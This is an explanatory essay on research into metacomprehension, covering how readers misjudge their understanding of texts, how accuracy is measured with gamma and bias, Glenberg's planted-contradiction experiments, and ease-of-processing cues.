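# Illusions of comprehension: why readers misjudge what they have understood and checked

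## How researchers compare what readers think they understood with what they understood

Metacomprehension is a reader's judgment of how well they have understood a text. Psychologists have compared this judgment with test scores since the early 1980s, mostly among university students reading short expository passages, and have usually found only a weak correlation. Readers often do not score best on the passages they feel surest they understood. In an extreme case, called the illusion of knowing, readers believe they have understood a text when they have not. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, identified it in readers who looked for contradictions in a text, missed one, and still rated their comprehension high.

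Readers' judgments of what they have understood or checked matter because people act on them. A student stops studying a chapter when it feels learned. An editor, a code reviewer or a person checking a chatbot's answer signs off when the text feels checked. In *Enhancing Calibration*, Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1986) explained that stopping early is risky for the student and carrying on may waste time, so stopping when the material feels learned works only if students' beliefs about what they have learned match what they have learned.

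Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design. Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2005), in *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension*, trace it to 1985 work by Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein. Participants read 15 texts, rated their comprehension of each, and took a test on each. The researchers then correlated each participant's ratings with that participant's test scores.

One of the 15 texts was a paragraph about hunger. It explained that rising blood glucose reduces eating by stimulating a satiety center in the brain, and that falling glucose induces eating by stimulating a hunger center. In the version that Glenberg and colleagues used in 1986, readers then saw this principle again on a form and marked, from 1 to 6, how confident they were of drawing correct inferences from it. On the next page, they were told that insulin injections lower blood glucose and had to judge,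 true or false, whether an injection would make a mammal that has eaten its fill eat more. The correct answer is true, but the paragraph never mentions insulin, so readers had to apply the principle to work it out.

### Relative accuracy, absolute accuracy and bias

Suppose a reader goes through five texts, predicts a score out of five for each, and then takes the tests.

| Text | Predicted score | Actual score |
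|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 5 | 3 |
| Antibiotics | 4 | 5 |
| Ice ages | 4 | 2 |
| Evolution | 3 | 4 |
| Monetary policy | 2 | 1 |

Bias is the average judgment minus the average performance. This reader predicted 3.6 on average and scored 3.0, so the bias is +0.6 questions, or mild overconfidence. A negative figure would mean underconfidence.

Absolute accuracy is how close the judged level of understanding comes to the measured level. One simple measure is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. The misses here are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, so the mean absolute error is 1.4 questions. That is more than twice the bias, because the reader underestimated their score on antibiotics and evolution and overestimated it on the rest, and these misses partly cancel in the bias. For memory judgments given as percentages, *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2008) defines perfect absolute accuracy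 as recalling none of the items rated 0, a fifth of the items rated 20, and so on.

Relative accuracy is how well the judgments separate the texts a reader understood better from those he or she understood worse. Its usual measure is gamma, a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1. To compute it, one goes through every pair of texts and asks whether the text with the higher prediction also got the higher score. With C for the number of pairs that confidence orders rightly and D for the number it orders wrongly,

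gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

Gamma excludes pairs that tie on either the prediction or the score. Five texts make ten pairs, but antibiotics and ice ages have the same prediction, which leaves nine. The reader predicted a higher score for volcanoes than for antibiotics, for volcanoes than for evolution, and for ice ages than for evolution, and was wrong each time. The reader ordered the other six pairs correctly. So C = 6, D = 3, and gamma is (6 − 3)/(6 + 3), or .33.

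Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, give a conversion that makes gamma easier to interpret. If V is the share of untied pairs that a person orders correctly, then gamma equals 2V − 1. Our reader ordered two thirds of the pairs correctly, which gives a gamma of about .33. A gamma of .27, about the average in this field, means that a reader's confidence ratings order 63.5% of untied pairs correctly. Tossing a coin would order 50% correctly on average, which corresponds to a gamma of zero.

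A reader can have a perfect score on one measure and the worst possible score on another. If the reader had lowered every prediction by two, gamma would still be .33, but the bias would change from +0.6 to −1.4. A second reader who predicts 3 for every text has no bias and a mean absolute error of 1.2, which is better than the first reader's, but these predictions don't show which texts he or she understood. Gamma can't be calculated in this case because every pair is a tie. A third reader who predicts 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5 also has no bias, but has a gamma of −1 because the predictions rank the texts in exactly the reverse order of the scores.

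The most useful measure depends on what the reader is going to do. Someone choosing which of five chapters to reread needs relative accuracy, while someone deciding whether to stop studying or sign a document needs an accurate estimate of how much they have understood. Reading researchers have mostly used relative accuracy, partly because bias depends on the test's difficulty. Harder questions on the same texts make the same predictions look overconfident. Some studies report all of these measures. Zagato, Pizzigallo and colleagues (2026), in *How sure am I?*, asked 407 Italian pupils how sure they were of each answer they had just given on a reading test, and computed separate indices for absolute accuracy, bias and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The primary school pupils overestimated their performance on expository texts and on questions that required inference.

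The term "calibration" can confuse readers of the original papers because its meaning varies. Glenberg and his colleagues used it for relative accuracy, the correlation between confidence and score. Many later writers reserve it for absolute accuracy and call relative accuracy "resolution".

### From near zero to about a quarter

In the first experiments, in 1985, participants judged whether they could draw inferences from the central principle of each text. According to Glenberg and colleagues, the correlation between confidence and performance did not differ reliably from zero, even though participants could see the principle while making the judgment. Neither practice nor asking for the judgment immediately before the test improved the correlation.

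Glenberg and Epstein wondered whether their students had no idea how hard the inferences would be, so in a second experiment they showed some students sample questions and answers for the first three texts. This made no significant difference. In a third experiment, students predicted their performance, attempted a question, rated their confidence in the answer, and then predicted their performance again. Matuschak, in notes on *Calibration of comprehension*, gives correlations of −.04 for the prediction made before any question, .33 for confidence in the answer, and .38 for the new prediction. (Glenberg and colleagues report the last as a Pearson correlation of .19; the higher figure is probably a gamma.) Trying a question gave students a better basis for predicting their performance than reading the text, which had given them very little.

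Ruth Maki and Sharon Berry (1984), in *Metacomprehension of text material*, got slightly better results with a longer and more ordinary text, a chapter from a psychology textbook. Students rated how well they would do on the material and took a multiple-choice test later. The ratings had some accuracy among students who scored above the median and none among those below it. Glenberg and colleagues give the average correlations as .15 for the higher-scoring students and −.03 for the lower-scoring ones, so accuracy was low even in the better half. When a second group took the test straight after reading, the correlation was .23 for the first half of the chapter and about zero for the second half.

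The average correlations rose slightly as researchers ran more studies. Wiley and colleagues cite Maki (1998), who reported a mean correlation of .27 across 25 studies from her own laboratory. In *Improving Students' Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Griffin, Mielicki and Wiley (2019) reported that several reviews had found about the same average for readers who get no special instructions or exercises.

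*How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) is the largest analysis so far. This meta-analysis statistically pooled results from 145 independent subgroups in 94 earlier studies and found an average correlation of .24, with a 95% confidence interval from .21 to .26. If that correlation is read as a gamma, readers order about 62% of untied pairs correctly. The interval is narrow enough to show that the average is low but, contrary to what the first experiments suggested, above zero.

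People can predict their own performance well on some tasks, but something about connected text makes the judgment harder. For lists of word pairs, Wiley and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which the correlation between predicted and actual recall reached .93.

Prinz and colleagues also looked for moderators, meaning features of a study associated with higher or lower accuracy. Accuracy varied with the reader's level of education, the use of practice texts, when readers made their predictions, and the format of the test questions. Zagato and colleagues summarize the meta-analysis as showing that young adults are more accurate than primary or secondary pupils. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, draw on the same moderators to recommend that teachers use practice texts, immediate predictions and suitable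 kinds of test. Accuracy did not differ reliably between stories and explanatory texts, though few of the studies had used stories. It also did not differ reliably between questions about facts and questions requiring inferences, which is surprising because much theory predicts a large difference.

### Memory for the wording and the situation model

The psychologist Walter Kintsch held that a reader builds several representations of a text at once. The surface representation is a memory of the exact words. The textbase is the meaning of the individual statements, more or less as the author put them. The situation model represents what the text describes, and to build it the reader has to connect the statements with each other and with prior knowledge. In an example from Wiley and colleagues, a passage describes blood flowing through the heart. A reader with only a textbase can repeat the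 sentences, while one with a good situation model can work out and explain how the blood moves.

Test questions can measure whether readers remember what a text states or whether they can draw inferences from it. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, wrote both kinds for a text on volcanoes. One question was how many of the world's volcanoes lie around the Pacific, which a single sentence of the text answers. Another was where a volcano is least likely to occur. The text never gives the correct answer, the middle of a continent, but readers can infer it from the statement that most volcanoes lie along the edges of continents, in island chains or under the sea.

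The memory and inference questions test different things. When the researchers let people keep the text in front of them, memory scores improved substantially but inference scores did not. In a separate sample, inference scores correlated at .52 with answers to open-ended how-and-why questions on the same topics, while memory scores correlated at .06. An examiner who asks only for facts could therefore learn very little about who has understood the material.

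Griffin and colleagues tested whether readers' predictions of their own scores fit their memory scores or their inference scores better. They had 120 undergraduates read six texts of 650 to 900 words, predict a score for each, and take a five-question memory test and a five-question inference test on every text. Students who knew only that a test was coming made predictions that fit their memory scores better, by 0.39 standard deviations. Telling students to expect questions on specific details, and giving them sample questions on other topics, increased this difference to 0.89. Telling students to expect questions that required connecting different parts of a text, again with samples, made their predictions fit their inference scores better, by 0.69.

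Two follow-ups help explain the reversal. An explanation alone produced it, but sample questions alone did not. It also occurred when students learned what kind of test to expect only after they had finished reading, when they could no longer read differently. So the students seem to have had usable evidence about their own understanding, but without guidance they relied on their memory of the text. Griffin and colleagues suggest that years of schooling may have taught them that a test means recalling what the book said. Psychologists call anything readers use to infer their own understanding a "cue", and readers often choose poor ones.

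A meta-analysis, however, found little difference between factual and inferential questions. One likely reason is that the label "inferential" has covered very mixed material. Wiley and colleagues re-examined 14 of Glenberg and Epstein's passages, which much of the later literature reused. Only six had a mainly explanatory structure, with causes or arguments for a reader to piece together. Five stated a principle and in most cases illustrated it, and three argued for or against a position. The question on the passage against capital punishment was also a poor test of understanding. The passage argues that one should not risk errors that nobody can correct or compensate for. Readers then had to judge whether the existence of artificial limbs bears on a disputed decision to amputate. A reader who followed the argument perfectly could still answer "incorrectly" by not accepting that an artificial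 limb compensates for a lost one, and it was possible to answer correctly without understanding the passage.

Because the pooled studies include materials like these, the lack of a difference between factual and inferential questions is weak evidence that the kind of test does not matter. The reviews' agreement on an average of about .27 is also somewhat less convincing, because they partly count the same experiments, and many of those experiments used the same paragraphs.

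### Could the measurements be at fault?

Glenberg and colleagues anticipated the objection that one true-or-false question per text is a poor measure of comprehension. A reader who has understood nothing still gets half of the questions right by guessing, and one who has understood nearly everything may miss the one point tested. Confidence can't predict these chance results. For a later experiment in the same series, they built a mathematical model to calculate how much guessing lowers the correlation between confidence and performance. If readers who lack the knowledge believe half the time that they have it, the highest possible correlation on a two-choice question is .5. The early results are therefore less poor than they seem when compared with a maximum of 1.

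They replied by asking more questions. In one experiment, 40 students got four questions on the ideas in each text. Gamma averaged .22 when the test followed immediately and −.13 after a delay of about 20 minutes, and the researchers concluded that unreliable tests were not the problem. That conclusion has not held up well. Looking back at the early work, Maki observed that later studies found accuracy above chance once they used more than one question per text. Five or six per text is now typical, according to Griffin and colleagues, and it is hard to use many more because a text of reasonable length supports only so many separate inferences. The objection that the tests were unreliable was therefore partly right, since better tests raised the correlation, but it then stayed at around .25.

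Gamma is also unstable when each person reads only a few texts, because five texts give at most ten pairs. For the reader in the table, one more wrong answer on evolution would have raised gamma from .33 to .50, and two more would have raised it to .75, with no change in what the reader believed. Mengelkamp and Bannert (2010) found this kind of instability when they tested learners before, during and at the end of a learning session. The absolute measures of accuracy were stable from one test to the next, but gamma and the other relative measures were not.

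Researchers usually defend gamma by pointing out that they average it over many readers, so chance errors in individual scores largely cancel out. That is a good defense for a pool of 145 subgroups but a poor one for the early experiments. In 1986 Glenberg and colleagues reported average gammas of .14 and .09 for inference questions in groups of 20 students, and neither differed reliably from zero. But individual students' gammas varied so widely (standard deviations of .65 and .72) that each average is uncertain by .30 or more in either direction. Those results are equally compatible with no accuracy at all and with the .27 found later. The Pearson correlations for the same students varied less and are compatible with accuracy only up to about .20. I would not make much of the apparent conflict between findings of zero accuracy in the 1980s and about .25 since.

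Gamma also has critics, and most of its problems come from dropping ties. Higham and Higham show this with an invented participant who rates 50 word pairs from 0 to 100 and later recalls 30 of them. Gamma is .904 when the ratings are sorted into ten bins, .915 with five bins and .932 with two. Coarser bins make more ties, and dropping those ties raises gamma. Readers can produce the same effect by marking nearly everything 5 or 6. Masson and Rotello (2009) examined this sensitivity to response bias, a person's general leaning towards high or low ratings. They recommended measures from signal detection theory, which aims to separate that leaning from the ability to tell right from wrong. Higham and Higham propose a smaller change, which is to keep gamma but compute it from the area under a signal detection curve. This gives about .88 for their participant.

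Benjamin and Diaz, in a 2008 chapter, also compared gamma with a signal detection measure. Griffin and colleagues cite them for a different criticism, that gamma counts only whether a pair of texts is in the right order and ignores how far apart the two texts were. They prefer the Pearson correlation, which takes those distances into account. The two measures can differ considerably. The reader in the table has a gamma of .33 and a Pearson correlation of .42, while in one of Glenberg and colleagues' experiments gamma was higher, at .40 compared with .26 for Pearson. Griffin and colleagues analyzed their own data with both measures and got the same pattern of results.

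Gamma's supposed independence of how well people do on the test, which helped make the measure popular, is less certain. Vuorre and Metcalfe treat it as an assumption that needs checking. Rahnev (2024), who ran such checks on 17 measures of metacognition, remarks that researchers had mostly assumed the properties of their measures. This matters most when comparing strong and weak readers, because a difference in gamma might partly reflect a difference in test scores.

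Even allowing for these problems, the average reader judges their own comprehension poorly. Unreliable tests lower the correlation, so true accuracy is probably somewhat better than .24 or .27, but dropping ties tends to raise gamma. A more promising criticism concerns the question researchers ask readers. The review *Metacomprehension* argues that the most common method may hold accuracy down, and describes another with which people reached high accuracy. In the standard experiment, readers must give a single rating for a whole text without knowing which five or six points the test will cover.

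## Readers who searched for contradictions and missed them

Three years before the first correlation studies, Glenberg and colleagues looked for the illusion of knowing by planting contradictions in texts, a method that needs no test questions. Markman had already used a similar method with schoolchildren in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*. Even 12-year-olds judged many plainly inconsistent essays comprehensible, although they could recall the information and were capable of the reasoning needed to notice the inconsistencies.

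The researchers began with two pilot studies, using a 1,600-word introduction to size constancy, the tendency of an object to look the same size whether near or far. Asterisks marked three key passages, one early, one in the middle and one late, and after each one readers rated their comprehension on a four-point scale. A sentence in the late passage contradicted something that readers could infer from the earlier text. Readers were free to reread. In the first pilot, all 24 students were "fairly certain" or "very certain" that they had understood the early passage, compared with 67% for the middle passage and 92% for the late one, which contained the contradiction.

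Perhaps these students were reluctant to admit confusion, or had rated each passage on its own. For the second pilot, the researchers told readers that the text existed in several versions, some hard to understand, and asked them to rate each passage in relation to what came before. In interviews afterwards, no one reported having seen the contradiction and explained it away. Confidence was lower for the early passage (63%) and the middle one (47%), but 95% were confident about the late one.

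About half of these readers did not claim to have understood the middle passage, so many of them had little chance of noticing that the late one conflicted with it. Glenberg and colleagues accept this, but reasonably reply that missing a contradiction in a hard text is unremarkable and that the surprising part is the confidence of those who missed it. However, they describe no comparison group that read a version of the late passage without the contradiction, so the pilots can't show whether the contradiction lowered confidence at all, or whether the late passage was easier to read than the middle one.

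### The main experiment

In the main experiment, the contradictions were much easier to catch. The two conflicting statements were always the last two sentences of the text. The experimenters told the 94 psychology students that the texts might contain contradictions and went through a practice text with two examples. When students found a contradiction, they wrote down the numbers of the two sentences and explained the conflict. They worked at their own pace with the text in front of them, so they did not have to rely on memory. After each text, they rated their understanding from 1 (very little) to 4 (very well).

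The last paragraph of one text, about politics and the media, reported that the American public was becoming politically unpredictable, with polls showing unexplained swings in party loyalty and in support for candidates. In the consistent version, the final sentence suggested that confusion, which discourages people from taking part in politics, might explain these erratic changes. One contradictory version had almost the same sentence but replaced the erratic changes with "this stability", as if the text had already mentioned it ("given" information). The other presented the stability as "new" information by saying that confusion may keep citizens out of politics and so make their opinions more stable.

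Each student read three texts: one without a contradiction, one with a "given" contradiction and one with a "new" contradiction. Half of the students read one-paragraph texts, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The researchers counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction and rated their understanding 3 or 4. Each row of the table covers 47 students.

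| Length of text and wording of contradiction | Missed it | Missed it, rated 3 or 4 | Confident misses as a share of all 47 | Found it, rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, given | 5 | 3 | .064 | 33 of 42 |
| One paragraph, new | 15 | 7 | .149 | 24 of 32 |
| Three paragraphs, given | 17 | 11 | .234 | 24 of 30 |
| Three paragraphs, new | 29 | 24 | .511 | 16 of 18 |

Confident misses were more common in the longer texts and with the "new" wording, and both differences were statistically significant. In the last condition, 29 of the 47 readers missed the contradiction. Of those 29, 24 (83%) rated their understanding 3 or 4, as did 16 of the 18 readers (89%) who found it, so the ratings barely distinguished the two groups. Comparing every reader who found the contradiction with every reader who missed it gives a gamma of −.03.

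Confidence was unrelated to detection mainly in the longer texts. The ratings were more informative for the one-paragraph texts, where students gave a 3 or 4 in 57 of the 74 cases in which they found the contradiction (77%) and in 10 of the 20 in which they missed it (50%). The same calculation gives a gamma of about .6 for these texts.

Glenberg and colleagues misreport two of their results in the original paper. Their summary says the "given" wording increased illusions, but their table and statistical tests show that the "new" wording did. They also write that students failed to detect up to 51% of the contradictions, but that figure covers only confident misses, and the highest total miss rate was 62%. Baker (1989), in *Metacognition, Comprehension Monitoring, and the Adult Reader*, puts the detection rate in this experiment at about 50%, but students found 122 of 188 contradictions,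 or 65%, across all four conditions. She also reports that Zabrucky and colleagues got similar results with the same passages in 1987.

Some of the "new" contradictions could be read charitably. A text on the Black Death said that the plague left landlords with far fewer serfs. The "new" version ended by explaining that the disease also killed many nobles, which broke the feudal bond, created a class of mobile workers and so increased the number of available workers. A reader could reasonably reconcile the two statements, since freed serfs can hire themselves out, and would then have some reason to feel that the text made sense. In a 1979 experiment that Baker describes, students reported only 38% of the problems she had planted in six passages, and their accounts showed that they had often resolved the problems themselves. Charitable readings might explain part of the effect of wording,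 but not the effect of length, because the short and long texts ended with the same sentences.

### Assuming that one understands

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume by default that they understand a text, and don't continually check. They keep this assumption until some part of comprehension fails and produces an error signal. An unfamiliar technical term can trigger one, as can a phrase like "this stability" when the text has described only change. Waiting for a signal takes little or no mental effort and doesn't interrupt reading. The assumption is usually reasonable, except in unfamiliar subjects, where the researchers suspect that people are worst at detecting their own ignorance.

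This account explains why wording affects whether readers notice a contradiction. When a sentence refers to something as already known, the reader looks for it in the earlier text, and failing to find a match alerts the reader to the contradiction. If the sentence presents the same information as new, the reader has no reason to look for a match and adds it to what the text has said so far.

The ratings fit the account less well. Students who found a contradiction had received an error signal, yet over all four conditions 80% of their ratings were 3 or 4, compared with 68% when they missed it. They may have felt, with good reason, that spotting the flaw showed they had understood the text. It is harder to explain why students who missed the contradiction in a one-paragraph text rated their understanding at only 2 in half of the cases. They may have struggled with the vocabulary, or sensed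 that something was wrong without being able to locate it. The researchers asked students to write down what made each text easy or hard, but they don't report the answers, which might have settled the question.

They also don't report how well students thought they had understood the texts without contradictions. The default assumption implies that readers who miss a contradiction are as confident as they would have been without it, and those ratings would have allowed a comparison.

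The researchers used the texts without contradictions to test another explanation. Students who read three paragraphs had more sentences to compare, and they might have become more reluctant to report a contradiction for fear of being wrong. If so, they should have raised fewer false alarms, but they raised more, at a rate of .30 compared with .17 for one-paragraph texts. Because longer texts offer more opportunities for false alarms, the researchers also counted only those involving the last two sentences, where the rates were .19 and .15. With 47 students in each group, that is about nine false alarms against seven. These numbers are too small to rule out a slight increase in caution, but they show no sign of one. The false alarms do show that readers can get an error signal when nothing is wrong, which the account doesn't explain.

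The illusion does not seem to have been confined to a few careless students. If they had produced most of the confident misses, students would tend to have either two or none. Among those who read three paragraphs, 18 had none, 23 had one and 6 had two, close to the 18.5, 22 and 6.5 or so expected if each miss were an independent matter of chance. This is a rough check, because each student read only two contradictory texts.

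In their 1986 report, Glenberg and colleagues described these results as poor calibration and put more weight on another source of confidence, familiarity with the subject. The two explanations are compatible, since a default assumption explains why readers don't doubt their understanding and familiarity may explain why they feel surer about some texts than others.

### Longer texts and weaker readers

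Adding two sound paragraphs raised the number of confident misses from 10 to 35, out of 94 cases in each condition. Students missed the contradiction more often, 46 times instead of 20, and the share of misses given a confidence rating of 3 or 4 rose from 50% to 76%. The two changes contributed about equally to the increase, since there would have been 23 confident misses if the share had stayed at 50%. This split is approximate because the 50% comes from only 20 cases.

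Readers of the longer texts unsurprisingly missed more contradictions, because they had many more pairs of sentences to compare. The short version of the politics text has three sentences, which make three pairs that could conflict, while the long version has ten sentences and 45 pairs. Glenberg and colleagues offer a different explanation, that readers of a longer text can connect the last sentence to more earlier ideas, and not all of those connections reveal the contradiction. They add that introductory paragraphs might help readers who expect an essay exam and are trying to mentally organize the whole text, but their own students expected true-or-false questions.

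The rise in confidence may come partly from asking students for one rating of the whole text. Someone who has followed nine sentences out of ten has fair grounds for a 3. Glenberg and Epstein raised this possibility in 1985, according to Baker, and it was one reason they changed their method. Some of the "illusion" in the longer texts may therefore be a reasonable overall judgment. A signature on a long document has the same problem, because one verdict has to cover every sentence.

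Conflicting statements in real documents are often far apart, and distance makes them harder to find. In a 1984 follow-up by Epstein, Glenberg and Bradley, high school chemistry students searched science texts for contradictions and rated their comprehension. According to Baker's summary, the students missed more contradictions when the two statements were in different paragraphs, when the second paraphrased the first instead of repeating its words, and when the conflict was implicit. They found few contradictions even in the easier conditions.

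Reading skill makes some difference. Baker describes a 1986 experiment in which Schommer and Surber gave people a moderately or very difficult passage. Some judged whether it was clearly written, and others prepared to teach its main points. They then rated their confidence, wrote a summary and answered three questions. Schommer and Surber counted an illusion of comprehension when someone was confident but got at least two questions wrong. Illusions were most common among people who had judged the clarity of the very difficult passage, and less common among those with higher vocabulary scores.

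The summaries suggest why some readers felt so sure. Readers who did badly and knew it wrote generally accurate summaries that left out key ideas. Those with the illusion included many of the key ideas but got the meaning of the passage wrong. Their interpretation seemed complete, so there was no obvious gap to notice. This evidence supports the idea of a default assumption and doesn't rely on planted contradictions.

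### Error signals that readers don't notice

Later experiments suggest that confident readers may still have received some error signal. In Baker and Anderson's *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, students read texts on a computer one sentence at a time. They slowed down at sentences that conflicted with earlier ones and looked back more often, whether or not they had been warned about inconsistencies. Yet when asked to point out the inconsistencies, they identified only 64%.

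In *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023), readers took longer over inconsistent sentences, but other readers who had to judge whether each of those sentences was consistent missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In a third experiment, the researchers turned the sentences into explicit questions, and people answered about as accurately after an inconsistent text as after a consistent one, so readers probably had the information they needed to spot the inconsistencies. The researchers propose that reading includes a passive check whose result doesn't always reach awareness.

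In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) repeated the judgment task online with 180 people and 20 short stories. In one story, two elderly men in a park see some men playing a card game, and later one of the two wants to go back to the chess game. Participants judged every sentence and wrongly accepted 43% of the inconsistent ones, while rejecting only about 5% of the corresponding sentences in consistent stories. Illustrating the earlier scene made no reliable difference. In a memory test after all the stories, participants who had read the inconsistent versions chose the original detail, such as the card game, about 70% of the time, so many had approved a sentence that conflicted with something they still remembered.

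Frick and Schüler did not ask how confident people were in these judgments, and readers may care less about a detail of a park game than about a flaw in an argument. Even so, the findings suggest a change to the 1982 account. Readers may stay confident either because they registered no problem or because they registered one without being aware of it.

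## Judging a text by how easy and familiar it feels

Even readers who assume by default that they understand will rate their understanding of one text 2 and of the next 4. In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) favors the cue-utilization account, on which people infer how much they know from whatever cues they have. The more obvious explanation, which Koriat calls the direct-access hypothesis, is that people look at what they have learned and report what they find. Koriat had people study lists of word pairs and predict, just after studying each pair, whether they would recall the second word on seeing the first. Reading researchers later applied the cue-utilization account to texts.

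On this account, nobody can inspect a memory or a situation model to see how strong or complete it is. Readers predicting a test score must therefore rely on cues they can observe, such as how technical the vocabulary looks, how long they spent on the text, or how quickly they recall its main point. They infer a likely score from these cues, often without noticing that they are doing so. The prediction will be accurate if whatever produced the cue also affects the test score, and inaccurate otherwise.

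So the accuracy of readers' judgments depends on how well a cue predicts their test scores and how closely their judgments follow that cue. Noushad, Van Gerven and de Bruin (2024) use the usual names for these, "diagnosticity" and "utilization", in *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention*. In a simple case, the two multiply. Suppose a reader's ratings correlate at .66 with some cue and have no other connection with the scores. If the cue correlates at .50 with the scores, the ratings will correlate with them at .66 × .50, or .33. If the cue correlates at only .04, the ratings will correlate at about .03, however carefully the reader makes them.

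Before studying a list, people can say which items look easy to learn, and Koriat cites an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio in which these first impressions correlated at about .50 with later recall. In another experiment, Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan had people study pairs of related words until they had recalled them correctly twice, and pairs of unrelated words until they had recalled them correctly eight times. People later remembered the unrelated pairs better, although they had predicted the opposite. Relatedness is normally a good cue, but here the amount of practice mattered more, and people gave it too little weight.

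### Evidence against direct access

A weak correlation between judgments and scores doesn't refute direct access. As Koriat concedes, people might read the strength of a memory correctly and still fail to recall it later for other reasons. An experiment by Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) is harder to reconcile with direct access. According to Dunlosky and Thiede (2013), in *Metamemory*, participants answered fairly easy general-knowledge questions and, after each answer, judged how likely they were to recall it later on a blank sheet of paper, without the question. The faster an answer had come to them, the more confident they were of recalling it, but they were less likely to recall the answers that had come fastest. If they could see the strength of their memories, they would not have been more confident about the answers they were less likely to recall.

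Outsiders can also predict a learner's performance surprisingly well. Glenberg and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which Vesonder and Voss asked learners to study sentences and predict their own recall, while observers saw the same sentences and predicted the learners' recall. The learners' predictions were somewhat more accurate overall, but no better than the observers' for sentences the learners had failed to recall after the first round of study. Much of what people know about their own learning seems to come from features of the material that anyone can see.

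Koriat sorts cues into three classes. Intrinsic cues belong to the material, such as the difficulty of a text's vocabulary. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of study, such as how many times someone has read the text. Mnemonic cues are the reader's own experiences, including how smoothly the text reads and how much of it comes to mind afterwards. Koriat expected people to give extrinsic cues too little weight, and found in four experiments that repeating word pairs and showing them for longer raised people's predictions of their recall less than it raised their actual recall. Repeated practice made people more underconfident but also better at telling which pairs they would remember, probably because they came to rely more on their experience of each pair than on how hard it looked.

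### How easily a text reads

The ease-of-processing hypothesis applies the cue account to reading. Dunlosky, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Does aging influence people's metacomprehension?*, define it as the idea that people judge how well they have learned a text by how easily they processed it. Rawson and Dunlosky (2002) tested it in *Are performance predictions for text based on ease of processing?* by varying the coherence of texts and comparing readers' predictions. Zaromb, Karpicke and Roediger (2010) cite these experiments as evidence that how easily readers understand a text while studying it influences how well they think they have comprehended it.

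This finding concerns what readers base their predictions on, and doesn't by itself show that the predictions are wrong. Readers usually understand a coherent text better because it makes the connections between its sentences clear, so a higher prediction for it is at least partly justified. To show that ease misleads people, an experimenter has to change how easy something feels without changing how well people learn it, or change the two in opposite directions.

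Benjamin and colleagues did the second of these with their blank sheet of paper. Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues (2011), in *The Ease-of-Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias*, did the first. They showed people single words in large or small type, and told them whether they would have further chances to study the words. People predicted better memory for words in large type, but the size of the type made no difference to what they remembered. Further study did improve their memory, yet it hardly affected their predictions. (Hard-to-read fonts have a more troubled experimental history.)

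Other experiments reviewed by Dunlosky and Thiede found the same pattern with kinds of ease unrelated to print. Hertzog and colleagues asked students to form a mental image linking two words and press the space bar when they had it. In all three experiments, students thought they were more likely to remember pairs whose images came quickly. Rhodes and Castel played words at different volumes, and people expected to remember the loud ones better.

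Difficulty can mislead readers in the same way. Zaromb and colleagues reasoned that readers should feel they understand an ambiguous sentence less well if they have to puzzle over it before hearing a clue than if the sentence already contains the clue. But the puzzling may be why they remember the sentence. Readers who stop studying what feels easy and return to what felt hard could then spend their time on the wrong material.

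### When ease is a good sign

Trusting ease is usually reasonable, even though it misled people in these experiments. *Easy comes, easy goes?* (Koriat, 2008) reports that people were more likely to recall items they had learned in less time or fewer attempts, and that they used this connection when predicting their recall. Benjamin and colleagues don't regard ease of retrieval as a poor basis for judgment, because an answer that comes quickly now will very often come quickly later. Their experiment broke that connection by removing the questions from the final test, but in most exams and conversations the question is there to prompt the answer.

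The defense is weaker for texts than for word pairs. Learning a word pair is nearly the same task as being tested on it, but a reader can follow a passage's sentences easily with only a textbase and still lack the situation model that inference questions require. Ease should therefore be a better guide to performance on memory questions than on inference questions. This fits the earlier finding that students who don't know what kind of test to expect predict their memory scores better than their inference scores.

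How easy a text feels is also a better guide to comprehension when the texts being compared differ a lot. A reader comparing a tax statute with a children's story can safely trust the feeling that the statute was harder. Among five chapters by the same competent author and editor, differences in ease will be small and may reflect the style of a paragraph or the reader's tiredness more than what the reader understood.

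### Feelings, beliefs and diagrams

Ease could affect judgments in two ways. Readers may respond to a feeling of smoothness without thinking about it, or they may reason from a belief, such as that large type helps memory. Koriat allows for both, distinguishing judgments based on a theory about memory from those based on experience. The difference matters for correcting the error, because information can change what readers believe but may have little effect on how easy a text feels.

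People's beliefs about memory clearly aren't enough to explain their predictions. Kornell and colleagues describe an experiment in which Koriat and others asked one group how many word pairs they would remember after ten minutes and another group how many they would remember after a week. The two groups made almost identical predictions, though the second group remembered far fewer pairs. Everyone knows that people forget, but the participants didn't use that knowledge, perhaps because nothing drew either group's attention to the other delay. From their own third experiment, Kornell and colleagues concluded that people's beliefs about memory were largely independent of their judgments of particular items, which supports the view that the type-size effect comes from a feeling.

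The evidence that belief shapes readers' judgements is stronger for diagrams. In *Metacomprehension judgements reflect the belief that diagrams improve learning from text* (Serra and Dunlosky, 2010), participants read a text with or without diagrams and rated their learning for each paragraph and overall. Those with diagrams gave higher ratings but also scored higher on the test, so their confidence was reasonable. A second experiment added a group whose pictures did not improve their scores. This group rated its learning as highly as the group with the useful diagrams.

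Serra and Dunlosky attribute the ratings to a belief that illustrated texts are easier to learn from. The second experiment rules out better learning as the explanation, but people may still have been responding to how the reading felt, since a useless picture might make a page more pleasant or less tiring to read. Asking people what they expect of pictures before they read anything would test the belief more cleanly.

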